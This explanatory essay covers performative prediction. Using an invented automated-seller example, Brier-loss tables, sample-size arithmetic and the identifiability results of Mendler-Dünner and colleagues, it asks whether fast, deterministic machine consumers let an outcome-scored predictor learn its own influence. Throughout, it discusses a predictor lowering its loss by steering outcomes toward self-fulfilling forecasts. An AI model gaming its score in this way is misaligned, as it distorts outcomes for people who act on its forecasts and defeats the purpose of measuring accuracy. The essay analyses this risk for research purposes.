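# Why fast, deterministic machine consumers make a predictor's influence learnable

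## How a forecast can change its own outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which the forecast affects the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. An eclipse forecast, by contrast, has no effect on the eclipse. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with a version of the loan example and brought the subject into machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence such as "I apologize", which performs an act instead of describing one.

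A forecast can make its own outcome more or less likely. When a video site displays a clip prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts tend to become less accurate once drivers hear them, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, because drivers switch to a road that is forecast to be clear and fill it up. Sometimes changing the outcome is the purpose of the forecast. Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can spend money on helping them, and if the help works, some of those predictions turn out wrong.

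A forecast usually affects its outcome through the people who act on it. Some drivers never open the navigation app, others distrust it, and those who follow it set off at different times, so the influence of any one forecast is usually small, slow and hard to distinguish from everything else that happens on a road. A *machine consumer* can take the place of those people. It is software, or a contract that executes automatically, that reads a forecast and acts on it without human judgement, and it can respond within moments and in the same way every time. Its *response rule* specifies how it turns the forecast into an action, such as "sell if the probability reaches 0.5".

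That regularity matters for an *outcome-scored predictor*, a system that its developers train or select by how well its forecasts match what later happens. If its forecasts also affect what happens, it can score well either by anticipating the outcome or by influencing it to match the forecast, and it might come to exploit that influence. Some predictors are already good enough for others to act on. In 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament with questions on a wide variety of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant gap, down from about 20 points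 in the second quarter of 2025.

### An invented example: the automated seller

Suppose a service publishes each morning the probability that an asset will close below a set price that day. One large holder of the asset trades through a program that sells if the published probability reaches 0.5. Heavy selling pushes the price down, so the asset closes below the set price with probability 0.9 if the program sells and 0.3 if it doesn't. The example is invented, and real markets are much messier, but it is simple enough to work through exactly.

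The *response curve*, written f(p), gives the probability of the event once the service has published forecast p. Here f(p) is 0.3 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0.9 for every forecast from 0.5 upwards. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is correct once published, so that f(p) = p. This curve has two, 0.3 and 0.9. If the service publishes 0.3, the program stays idle and the event happens on 30% of days. If the service publishes 0.9, the program sells and the event happens on 90% of days. Someone auditing the service's record would find perfect accuracy in both cases, but the difference between them is large for anyone else who holds the asset.

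To compare forecasts one needs a score. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 costs 0.49 on a day when the event happens and 0.09 on a day when it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the average loss of a forecast p works out as

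(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term is the forecaster's error. The right-hand term measures how unpredictable the event itself is, and it falls from a peak of 0.25 for an even chance to zero for a certainty. Normally the forecaster can't change q, so the best policy is to remove the error by reporting p = q. This is why the Brier loss is a sensible way to pay a weather forecaster. But when the forecast changes q, it can also lower the right-hand term.

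Putting the response curve in place of q gives the average loss for each figure that the service might publish:

| Published forecast | Does the program sell? | Probability of the event | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.49 | No | 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The two fixed points are equally accurate, but 0.9 has less than half the loss of 0.3 because the selling makes the event more predictable. The forecast of 0.6 is wrong by 30 percentage points, yet it also has a lower loss than the perfectly accurate forecast of 0.3. A low loss alone therefore does not show that a forecaster has described the world well, because the forecast may have moved the world into a state that is easier to predict.

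### Whether any published forecast can be right

The running example has two correct forecasts, but nothing so far guarantees that every case has even one. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a formal reply for prices, and Herbert Simon gave one for election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal effect, from public ones, which may have one, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

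Their answer, and Simon's, was that some forecast will come true after publication as long as the resulting probability varies continuously with the published forecast. In a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. The response curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, since no probability is less than 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, since none is more than 1. A continuous curve between those edges must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast matches the resulting probability.

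A program with a threshold lifts the pencil. In the example the curve jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 at the point where the figure reaches 0.5, so the 1954 argument does not apply, and the two fixed points exist only because the invented numbers happen to allow them. Replace the seller with a buyer that steps in to support the price whenever the figure reaches 0.5. Say that the event has probability 0.7 if the buyer stays out and 0.2 if it steps in. Any forecast below 0.5 is now too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. The service has no correct number to publish, which is just the predicament that Morgenstern described. (Many buyers with different thresholds would smooth the jump into something closer to a slope, and a fixed point would become likely again.)

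A mechanical response to a forecast can allow one correct forecast, several, or none. The case with several matters most for exploitation, because accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor makes.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues generalised this picture from a single published number to a whole predictive model. A model has parameters, written θ, and turns whatever it observes about a case into a forecast. In ordinary supervised learning, cases and outcomes come from one fixed distribution, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which assigns to each model the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once someone deploys that model. The natural measure of quality is then the *performative risk*, the average loss of a model on the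 data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, for instance the Brier loss. The parameters now appear both in the loss and in the source of the data, so a good model can be defined in two different ways.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces. Its developers could deploy it, retrain from scratch on the resulting data and get the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. If the service can publish only one figure a day, then θ is that figure, and 0.3 and 0.9 are both stable but only 0.9 is optimal.

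An optimal model need not be stable, either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1, shifts the probability of heads by μX. The model forecasts this probability as ½ + θX, and the forecast shifts it slightly further, by εθX, making it ½ + μX + εθX. If the forecast has no performative effect (ε = 0), the best choice is θ = μ. If it has one, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

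When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and X = +1, the stable model forecasts 0.722 and heads comes up 72.2% of the time, while the optimal model forecasts 0.75 and heads comes up 72.5% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is more extreme than the actual frequency, but it also pushes the coin slightly further from an even chance, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. The gain is tiny, with an average loss of 0.2000 against 0.2006 for the stable model. With the automated seller, it was 0.09 against 0.21. How much a model can gain by shifting the outcome depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, and the coin's weak response leaves very little to gain.

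Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name two ways a new model can achieve low performative risk. *Learning* means doing well on the current data. *Steering* means shifting the data towards a distribution that allows a lower loss. Suppose the service has been publishing 0.3 and considers changing to 0.9. On the outcomes seen so far, a forecast of 0.9 would average a loss of 0.57. Publishing 0.9 would trigger the selling and reduce the loss by 0.48, to 0.09. All of the improvement comes from steering, so scoring the new forecast against the old outcomes would make the change look like a serious mistake.

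The same numbers show why stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can test for stability with data from the deployed model alone. Testing for optimality requires comparing that model with every other model, each on the data it would have produced, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the available data generally contain no information about those alternatives. They liken stable points to echo chambers. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that finding the optimum usually requires exploring the entire distribution map, even when the map is very smooth.

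The framework has no memory, meaning that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This is a strong assumption about people, who remember last week's bad forecast. It is more natural for a program that applies an unchanged rule every morning, though the market around the program can still change. The framework also lets a model alter the cases as well as the outcomes, as when borrowers change their payment habits to raise their credit scores. The automated seller belongs to a simpler special case that Kehrenberg and colleagues call outcome performativity, in which the forecast changes only whether the event happens.

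### Influence, evidence and reward

Even if a forecast moves the outcome, the predictor won't necessarily learn to move it. Three separate questions lie between those two claims, and each can have a different answer.

A forecast affects the outcome if the response curve is not flat. The asset's curve is not flat, and this would be true even if the service had no information about the seller and nobody had ever kept a record of the service's forecasts.

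Even a large and perfectly regular effect can be impossible to detect from past records. If the service has published 0.3 every morning for ten years, and the program has never sold, the records show an event that happens on 30% of days. They would show the same thing if the program did not exist, so no amount of further data of this kind would reveal the effect. Statisticians call an effect *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the assumptions one is willing to make, would determine it uniquely. This effect is not identifiable from those records, and whether it can be made identifiable depends largely on which forecasts the service has been willing to publish.

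Training does not always reward a predictor for using its effect on outcomes. The developers might know the response curve exactly but train the predictor only on events that resolved before it made any forecasts. A habit of forecasting 0.9 would then bring no reward from influencing outcomes, because those outcomes are already fixed. Conversely, selection can reward the effect even when no one knows about it. Suppose a firm runs several predictors, each on its own copy of this market with its own automated seller, and after a year keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. If one predictor published 0.9 from the start while the others published 0.3, the firm will most likely keep that one, even though neither the firm nor the predictor has inferred that there is a seller.

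## The case that automated consumers make a forecaster's influence easy to learn

A service that has published 0.3 every morning for ten years has no evidence that the automated seller exists. Suppose instead that some of its forecasts have stayed below 0.5 and others have reached it. The outcomes then contain evidence of the seller, and the case for worrying about automated consumers is that very few outcomes would be enough to find it. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

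1. Each forecast has a larger effect, because one program can control a large position and many copies of it can act on the same figure at once.
2. The response contains less noise, because a program with a fixed rule does the same thing whenever it reads the same number.
3. Outcomes arrive sooner, because a program acts within moments and so suits forecasts that resolve within hours or days.
4. Near-identical cases recur, because a program can consult a forecast every morning or even every minute.
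5. Fewer other events come between the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast accounts for more of what happens.

If all five hold, a predictor trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts would need far less data to learn its influence on those outcomes than it would with human readers.

No single author makes the whole argument, and the version here joins claims that several people have made for different purposes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supplies the basic situation, a stock-price predictor that learns from prices recorded after traders have acted on its predictions, and which therefore has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Predictors as Agents*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, holds that a powerful enough predictor will learn that its own predictions affect what it observes. (Its author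 later withdrew a further claim, that the predictor would go on to choose whichever self-fulfilling prediction scored best.)

The contrast with people rests on other sources. *Predicting perverse donors*, an essay on the related site LessWrong, says that people's decisions about donations are not normally very sensitive to predictions, and that self-confirming predictions of any kind, notably in politics, have usually had a small effect on an outcome that was already finely balanced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, reports that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. A proof in work on people who try to get past a cutoff supports the claim that exact responders behave more abruptly than error-prone ones. The steps about repetition and intervening events are ordinary statistics.

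### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose someone wants to know whether an event happens at different rates after low forecasts and after high ones. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The usual settings allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and require an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of cases needed on each side is then about

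7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal-distribution values for those settings. The bracket measures the chance variation in the outcomes and is at most 0.5. The divisor is the square of the difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

If human readers react in a scattered way that moves the event's rate from 0.30 to 0.31, the formula gives about 33,000 cases on each side. For the automated seller, which moves the rate from 0.30 to 0.90, the formula gives 7. The formula's normal approximation is poor for so few cases, and Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use it, gives 12. With either figure, detecting the human response takes thousands of times as many cases.

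A learning system doesn't run significance tests, of course. These figures show how much evidence the outcomes contain, and a particular training procedure may extract that evidence less efficiently or not at all. They are still useful for seeing which of the five steps does the work, because one can change the seller one feature at a time:

| Version of the seller | Event rate after a forecast below 0.5 | Event rate after 0.5 or more | Cases needed on each side |
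|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.30 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Follows its rule on 80% of mornings and does the opposite on the rest | 0.42 | 0.78 | 25 |
| Follows its rule exactly but holds a sixtieth as much of the asset | 0.30 | 0.31 | 33,000 |
| As first described, but the forecast is for 90 days ahead | 0.30 | 0.37 | over 700 |

The size of the effect matters most. Although the small seller is perfectly deterministic, its influence is as hard to detect as the human crowd's. (The table assumes that the effect on the event is proportional to the amount sold.) The large, erratic seller departs from its rule one morning in five, yet its influence can still be detected within a couple of months. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) defines the performative response rate as the share of people in a sample who change their behaviour because of a prediction, such as drivers who switch route.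 If sixty people each held an equal part of the large seller's position and only one of them followed the forecast, the response rate would be one in sixty and the effect would again be a single percentage point. Automation helps mainly by putting the whole position under one rule.

Noise in the response matters only by narrowing the gap between the two rates. At 80% reliability the gap is still 36 points. At 60% it falls to 12, with rates of 0.54 and 0.66, and the number of cases needed rises to about 260. By this arithmetic, determinism helps a lot compared with near-random behaviour but only a little compared with behaviour that is merely unreliable. Experiments that vary the noise are a better guide to what an actual learning algorithm does.

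All these rates are invented, and nobody yet knows how typical they are. In their survey of the field, Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it very difficult to collect real data on how a population responds to successive deployed models, and they know of no work that has done so.

### Waiting, repeating and dilution

Seven cases on each side make fourteen. If the service waits for each question to resolve before sending the next, fourteen questions take two weeks at one day each, or 1,260 days (about three and a half years) at 90 days each. A predictor that adjusts after every outcome and then tries again gets 365 attempts a year with one-day questions and about four with 90-day questions.

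If the service instead issued a new 90-day forecast every morning, the fourteenth outcome would arrive after about 103 days. But forecasts issued on consecutive mornings share 89 days and will usually resolve the same way, so the fourteen outcomes contain much less information than fourteen from forecasts that don't overlap.

Frequent repetition has the same problem. Naqvi and colleagues warn researchers against treating pupils in one classroom as independent cases, and their correction also applies to forecasts made on the same day. If m cases share a cluster and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of cases is m divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A program that reads a new forecast every minute produces 1,440 cases a day. With a correlation of only 0.05, these count as about 20 independent cases, and reading a forecast every second would not raise the number above 20. The repetitions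 therefore need to be spread across many separate days or markets.

A longer interval also shrinks the effect. Suppose the asset's daily price changes are independent and normally distributed, and the selling permanently lowers the price by a fixed amount. To raise a one-day probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the drop must be about 1.8 times the standard deviation of a day's change. Over 90 days the standard deviation grows by a factor of √90, or about 9.5, so the same drop raises a probability of 0.3 only to about 0.37. Detecting that takes more than 700 cases on each side, which would take some 350 years if the questions were asked one after another.

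In this example, waiting makes the search 90 times longer, and dilution makes it roughly another 100 times longer. The example also assumes that the sale moves the price permanently, which makes the influence easier to detect. If the price recovered within a week, the 90-day outcome would contain no trace of the sale. The steps about speed and intervening events are therefore at least as important as the one about noise, although determinism is the more striking property of software.

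Cases where forecasts influence people tend to fail on several of these counts at once. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a collection on LessWrong, includes a summer 2014 forecast that there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015. It was a gross overestimate, and it may have helped bring about the international response that contained the disease. Even if the forecast had a very large effect, no predictor could learn a general lesson about its influence from one such forecast in one epidemic, with months of other decisions between the forecast and the result.

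### What determinism leaves random

A deterministic program makes only its own action predictable. The asset still closes above the set price on 10% of the days when the seller sells, and below it on 30% of the days when the seller does not. This variation remains however regular the seller is, because other people trade the asset for their own reasons.

If the predictor could observe the sales, a single forecast on each side of the threshold would show that they change, but an outcome-scored predictor observes only the closing price. Suppose the service publishes 0.9 and the asset closes below the set price. This is three times as likely if the seller exists as if it doesn't (0.9 against 0.3), which is fairly weak evidence. A close above the set price is seven times as likely if there is no seller (0.7 against 0.1). Such evidence takes several mornings to become convincing, which is why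 the formula gives 7 cases and not 1.

A response rule can also have inputs that the predictor never observes. The program might sell only while it has some of the asset left, or only if it did not sell the day before. It would still be deterministic, but the same forecast would lead to a sale on some mornings and not on others. To the predictor, a fixed rule with hidden inputs can be indistinguishable from an unreliable one, so the second step's "same number in, same action out" holds only if the forecast is the only input that varies.

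### Blurred and shared thresholds

So far there has been one program with one threshold. Replace it with a hundred programs that each control a hundredth of the position, and give each its own threshold, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.2 now sets off about 20 of them and a forecast of 0.7 about 70. The response curve becomes very nearly a straight line,

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

Each of these programs is as mechanical as the original seller, but together they respond as smoothly as a crowd of people. Raising the forecast from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the event's probability from 0.60 to 0.63, and detecting that change takes about 4,100 cases at each forecast. The event's probability still ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, but observing the full difference requires comparing forecasts near 0 with forecasts near 1.

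The jump returns when programs share code. Suppose programs using the same vendor's software control half of the position and keep its default threshold of 0.5, while the other thresholds remain spread out. The event's probability then jumps from 0.45 to 0.75 at that threshold, and about 38 cases on each side are enough to detect the jump. The argument therefore depends less on how many consumers are automated than on how much money the same line of code controls.

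Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved a related result about people who alter their own data to get past a cutoff, as a loan applicant might work to improve a credit score. If everyone knows the exact cutoff and acts in their own best interest, those who change their data move just far enough to reach it. This leaves a gap in the distribution of scores just below the cutoff and makes the population's response to a change in the rule discontinuous. The discontinuity remains even if changing is harder for some people than for others, because everyone still aims at the same cutoff. It disappears if people misjudge where the cutoff is.

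Real people's behaviour mostly doesn't produce such jumps. A set of American credit scores from 2003 looks continuous, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans, and restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant break at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. The exception is New York's high-school exit exams, where scores bunched just above the pass marks until 2012 because the teachers who graded them knew the marks and could adjust the scores. The bunching disappeared when the state changed the grading procedure. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that sharp breaks can arise where people have perfect information and perfect control. They offer this as a criticism of the standard model of human behaviour, but a program that reads a published number without error and acts on it exactly fits that model much better than a loan applicant does.

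A sharp response also has a drawback for the predictor, because the guarantee that repeated retraining settles down does not cover it. In the original theory of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data never shift by more than the sensitivity, ε, times the change in the model. No value of ε fits the automated seller. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but lead to rates that are 0.6 apart, and a closer pair gives an even larger ratio. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) allows discontinuous responses, but its method searches for stable models, which need not be the ones that gain most from their influence.

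A method that compares nearby forecasts can miss a threshold. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) estimates the effect of the population's response from small changes in what the developer deploys. Such a comparison would find nothing around 0.3, because the seller ignores forecasts of 0.30 and 0.35 alike. With the hundred different thresholds, the same small change would produce a faint signal wherever the forecast started. A predictor can thus detect a single sharp threshold very easily, but only if its forecasts cross it.

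### Which real consumers fit the description

Some loan contracts contain a fixed response rule. The interest rate on *performance-sensitive debt* depends on a measure of the borrower's financial health, and *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies the $900 billion of this debt whose rate depends only on credit ratings. The Walt Disney Company's $2.25 billion credit facility from 2005 charged 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above a benchmark rate if the company's rating was A or A+, 14 if it was A−, and up to 30 at the bottom of the scale. A rating is in effect a forecast about default, and a higher interest rate makes default more likely. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) shows in a model that several sets of ratings can all be accurate, because high ratings keep debt cheap and defaults rare, while low ratings make debt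 expensive and defaults more common. In the same way, 0.3 and 0.9 are both correct forecasts for the asset.

The response is fully deterministic, but nearly every other condition fails. The fall from A to A− would have cost Disney at most about $225,000 a year, a trivial amount for a company its size. The thresholds differ between contracts. Herpfer and Maturana's figures imply that an agency downgrades a borrower in about 2.6% of quarters, or roughly once every ten years, and a default may take years more to follow.

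Agencies are less likely to downgrade a borrower when these clauses would then raise its interest costs. Herpfer and Maturana attribute this to the fees borrowers pay for their ratings. The agencies' behaviour shows that a mechanical consumer can distort a forecaster's judgement, but they know that ratings affect borrowing costs and did not need to learn this from outcomes.

*Smart contracts*, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, are much faster. Many of them lend cryptocurrency against collateral, and once the collateral falls below a fixed level relative to the debt, anyone may sell it off. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) reports that advanced bots now do most of this selling. In *Liquidations*, Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) found that a price change of only 3% could expose more than $10 million of loans on one platform,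 Compound, to forced sale. These contracts respond to current prices, however, so a forecaster could trigger them only by first moving the price some other way.

Some contracts already act on forecasts. Allora, a network that supplies machine-learning forecasts, has announced an automated vault that trades SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, whenever the network's eight-hour price forecast differs enough from the market price. Eight-hour questions give about 1,100 separate outcomes a year, which is enough to detect a large effect. But the vault commits only 2–4% of its balance to each trade and adjusts the amount to the strength of the signal, so its response is probably small and graded. If its trades moved the probability of a price rise by one percentage point, detecting the effect would take about 66,000 outcomes, or 60 years. Allora also invites other developers to connect its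 forecasts directly to decisions that their contracts already make, such as how much to borrow. If many of them did so with the same default settings, their combined effect could be much larger and need far fewer outcomes to detect.

The purest example of a threshold rule is a prototype, a 2026 hackathon project listed by Chainlink in which a contract receives a risk score every 60 seconds and withdraws all of its users' funds if the score reaches 70. The contract is fast and deterministic and checks the score often, but the score comes from a fixed formula that nobody trains on outcomes. In a decision market, the forecast comes from traders, and a contract adopts a proposal if one average price exceeds another by a set margin, which is 3% in the example in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. The forecast alone settles the decision, but proposals differ, so there are few near-identical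 cases to learn from.

The best-measured effect of machine-read scores comes from ordinary stock markets. Vendors sell automatic ratings of news articles that can tell traders within milliseconds whether an article is relevant and whether it is good news (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, *First to ‘read’ the news*, 2015). Some ratings are wrong, and the vendor later corrects them. In *First to "Read" the News* (2018), von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa compared the real-time ratings with the corrected ones to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the news. The ratings moved prices regardless of what the article contained, but the distortions from wrong ratings were small and the market corrected them quickly. This is evidence that machines respond fast but not strongly. Scoring a forecast at the end of the day might therefore miss an effect that was present a few minutes after publication.

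People who watch the same screen can also react quickly, much like the automated seller. In *Front Page News*, Fedyk (2017) compared similar articles that did and did not appear on the front page of the Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service for finance professionals. The front-page position raised trading volume by 280% and price changes by 180% within ten minutes.

Agents built on language models are the hardest to classify. They read a forecast quickly, but they usually choose each word of their answer partly at random, and a parameter called the temperature sets how much. At temperature zero, with software that removes other sources of variation, they can be almost perfectly consistent. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. Commercial providers promise less consistency, and *Machine Spirits*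 (2026) notes that OpenAI describes replies as only "(mostly) deterministic" even when the user fixes the random seed.

In normal use the variation can be much larger. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) gave models the same scenario three times at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of what to trade, or in which direction, in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. The operator runs the Qwen models in production, partly because they are much cheaper. Models seem to vary less when the decision is narrower. When agents sorted compliance cases in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), three models reached the same decision every time on 82%, 86% and 100% of the cases. That much irregularity would slow a predictor's learning only a little if the agent's position were large, since the seller that followed its rule on only 80% of mornings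 took about 25 cases to find.

Sampling is probably a smaller obstacle than the other influences on the agent's decision. A trading agent's prompt contains prices and news as well as the forecast, so an identical prompt hardly ever recurs. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that one different action early in a run can change every later decision, so the agent may hold a different portfolio the next time it sees the same forecast. *TrustTrade* (2026) found that different agents also disagree in identical market conditions. A population of them would blur the response, as a spread of thresholds does. Operators also replace the underlying models often. Each replacement can give the forecaster a new response curve to learn, and outcomes collected under the old model may then mislead it.

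## The objection that a predictable consumer does not make the effect identifiable

The case counts for the automated seller were based on the assumption that mornings with high and low forecasts differ only in the forecast. This assumption fails for a competent service, because it looks at the market before it publishes. Suppose it reads the overnight news, publishes 0.9 after bad news and 0.3 otherwise, and turns out to be exactly right. The asset then closes below the set price on 90% of the bad-news days and on 30% of the others.

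Two different markets would produce that record. In one, there is no seller, and bad news directly makes the event more likely. In the other, the news has no direct effect, and the whole difference comes from the program, which sells whenever the forecast reaches 0.5.

| Overnight news | Forecast | Does this combination occur? | Event rate if only the news matters | Event rate if only the seller matters |
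|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.9 | No | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0.3 | No | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two markets have the same event rates in the two combinations that occur and differ only in the two that don't. Another ten thousand mornings of data would only make the estimates more precise where the markets already agree. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. Their result is the most serious objection to the idea that automated consumers make a forecaster's influence easy to learn.

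### The causal graph and the target

Their causal graph has three variables. X is the set of features the forecaster observes about a case, Ŷ is the forecast, and Y is the outcome. One arrow runs from X to Ŷ because the forecaster computes the forecast from the features, and another runs from X to Y because the features also affect the outcome directly. The third arrow, from Ŷ to Y, is the performative effect, which ordinary supervised learning leaves out. Each case is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of features, and the outcome may contain noise that averages to zero.

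The quantity they want to learn is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

E stands for the average. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting the forecast to ŷ from outside instead of letting the forecaster produce it. For an event coded 0 or 1, M is again the response curve f(p), but with a separate curve for each situation x. Anyone who knew M could put a new forecasting model's forecasts into the formula and work out their effects before deploying the model.

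To estimate M, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model, which they call a meta-model, to predict the outcome from the features and the recorded forecast together. This can work only if M is identifiable. They define M as identifiable if every function that satisfies the stated assumptions and matches M on all pairs of features and forecast in the data also matches M on all other pairs.

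### A forecast that the features fully determine

Most forecasting models are deterministic, meaning that they give the same forecast, s(x), whenever they receive the same features x. Proposition 3 states that M is not identifiable with such a model if the outcome depends on the forecast and more than one forecast is possible.

The proof constructs a rival explanation,

h(x, ŷ) = M(x, s(x)).

This function takes a forecast as an input, but its output does not depend on it. For each x it returns the average outcome under the forecast that the old model gave there. Every recorded case has ŷ = s(x), so h fits the records exactly as well as M does. If a new model gives a different forecast in a situation where the forecast affects the outcome, M's output changes while h's stays the same. h is then wrong about the new model, and the old records could not have shown this. If the true market is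 the one with the seller, h is the "only the news matters" column of the table.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare the problem to fitting a linear regression with two perfectly correlated inputs, where the data cannot determine how much weight each input should get. Researchers in causal inference call this problem a *lack of overlap*, or a lack of positivity.

The proof does not depend on how the consumer behaves. Noise in the response doesn't matter, because M is an average and the definition already assumes unlimited data. Even if the seller were perfectly reliable, acted instantly and held half of the market, both columns of the table would still fit. Identifying the effect requires variation in the forecast, which a more precise response doesn't provide. Larger effects, less noise and faster outcomes all reduce the number of informative cases a learner needs, but they can't make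 uninformative cases informative.

A precise consumer can even remove evidence that a sloppy one would have supplied. Suppose that the seller departs from its rule at random on one morning in five and that an analyst can see its sales. Some bad-news mornings then have a sale and others don't, although the forecast was 0.9 on all of them. If the asset closes below the set price on 90% of the mornings with a sale and 30% of those without, the selling must be responsible and not the news. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that randomness in a decision between the forecast and the outcome can identify the effect in this way, provided that the forecast matters only through that decision. A perfectly obedient program sells on every bad-news morning and on no other, which ties its sales to the news as tightly as the forecasts. (A predictor that sees only the closing price can't use either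 kind of seller for this comparison.)

### Randomised forecasts

The most direct remedy is to stop the features from fully determining the forecast. Proposition 4 assumes *output overlap*, which means that any forecast the new model might give in a situation could also have come from the old model in that situation. M is then identifiable for every pair of features and forecast that the new model would produce. The proposition assumes nothing about the shape of the response, so it covers any response, including thresholds and straight lines.

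The range of the noise determines which models the records support conclusions about. Some organisations already add random noise to what they publish to protect privacy. They usually use Laplace noise, which can take any value, so the records would support conclusions about any future model. If the noise never exceeds 0.05, the records support conclusions only about models whose forecasts stay within 0.05 of the current ones. A service that publishes 0.3 with noise of that size would learn nothing about a seller that acts only when the forecast reaches 0.5.

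Deliberate noise also has drawbacks. A lender would have to give applicants random interest rates to see who repays, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation rules out, and a company that sells forecasts has a reason not to make them less accurate. Measurement error sometimes provides variation without deliberate noise. A student's performance at college depends on ability, but a forecast of it may use an admissions test score, which measures ability with some error. The error shifts the forecast without changing the ability, so two equally able students can receive different forecasts. Using this variation requires outside knowledge about the structure of the measurement error.

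Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) show in *Actions Have Consequences* that, without randomisation, comparing the outcomes of cases a classifier labelled 1 with those it labelled 0 is an unreliable test for performativity. A useful classifier sorts cases into groups that already differ, so the comparison will often show an effect where there is none. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning each label by coin toss before anyone trains a model, and then comparing the two groups.

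Once the forecasts are random, sample-size calculations are valid again. For the automated seller, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 5 cases on each side, where the earlier formula gave 7. Their figure is lower because it is the sample size at which an average sample just reaches significance, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting the effect instead of 80%.

Their one test on real data shows that an identifiable effect can still be very hard to detect. They used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. Position made a statistically significant difference in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was tiny and clicks were rare, and they detected the effect in only 52% of random samples of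 100,000.

### Forecasts more complex than the direct relationship

Without randomness, the data have to be combined with assumptions about how the world works. Proposition 5 assumes that the features and the forecast contribute separately to the outcome,

Y = g(x) + bŷ + noise,

and that the direct part, g, belongs to a known family of functions, such as the linear ones. M is then identifiable if the forecasting function s is too complex to be a multiple of any member of that family. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a forecaster *overparameterized*.

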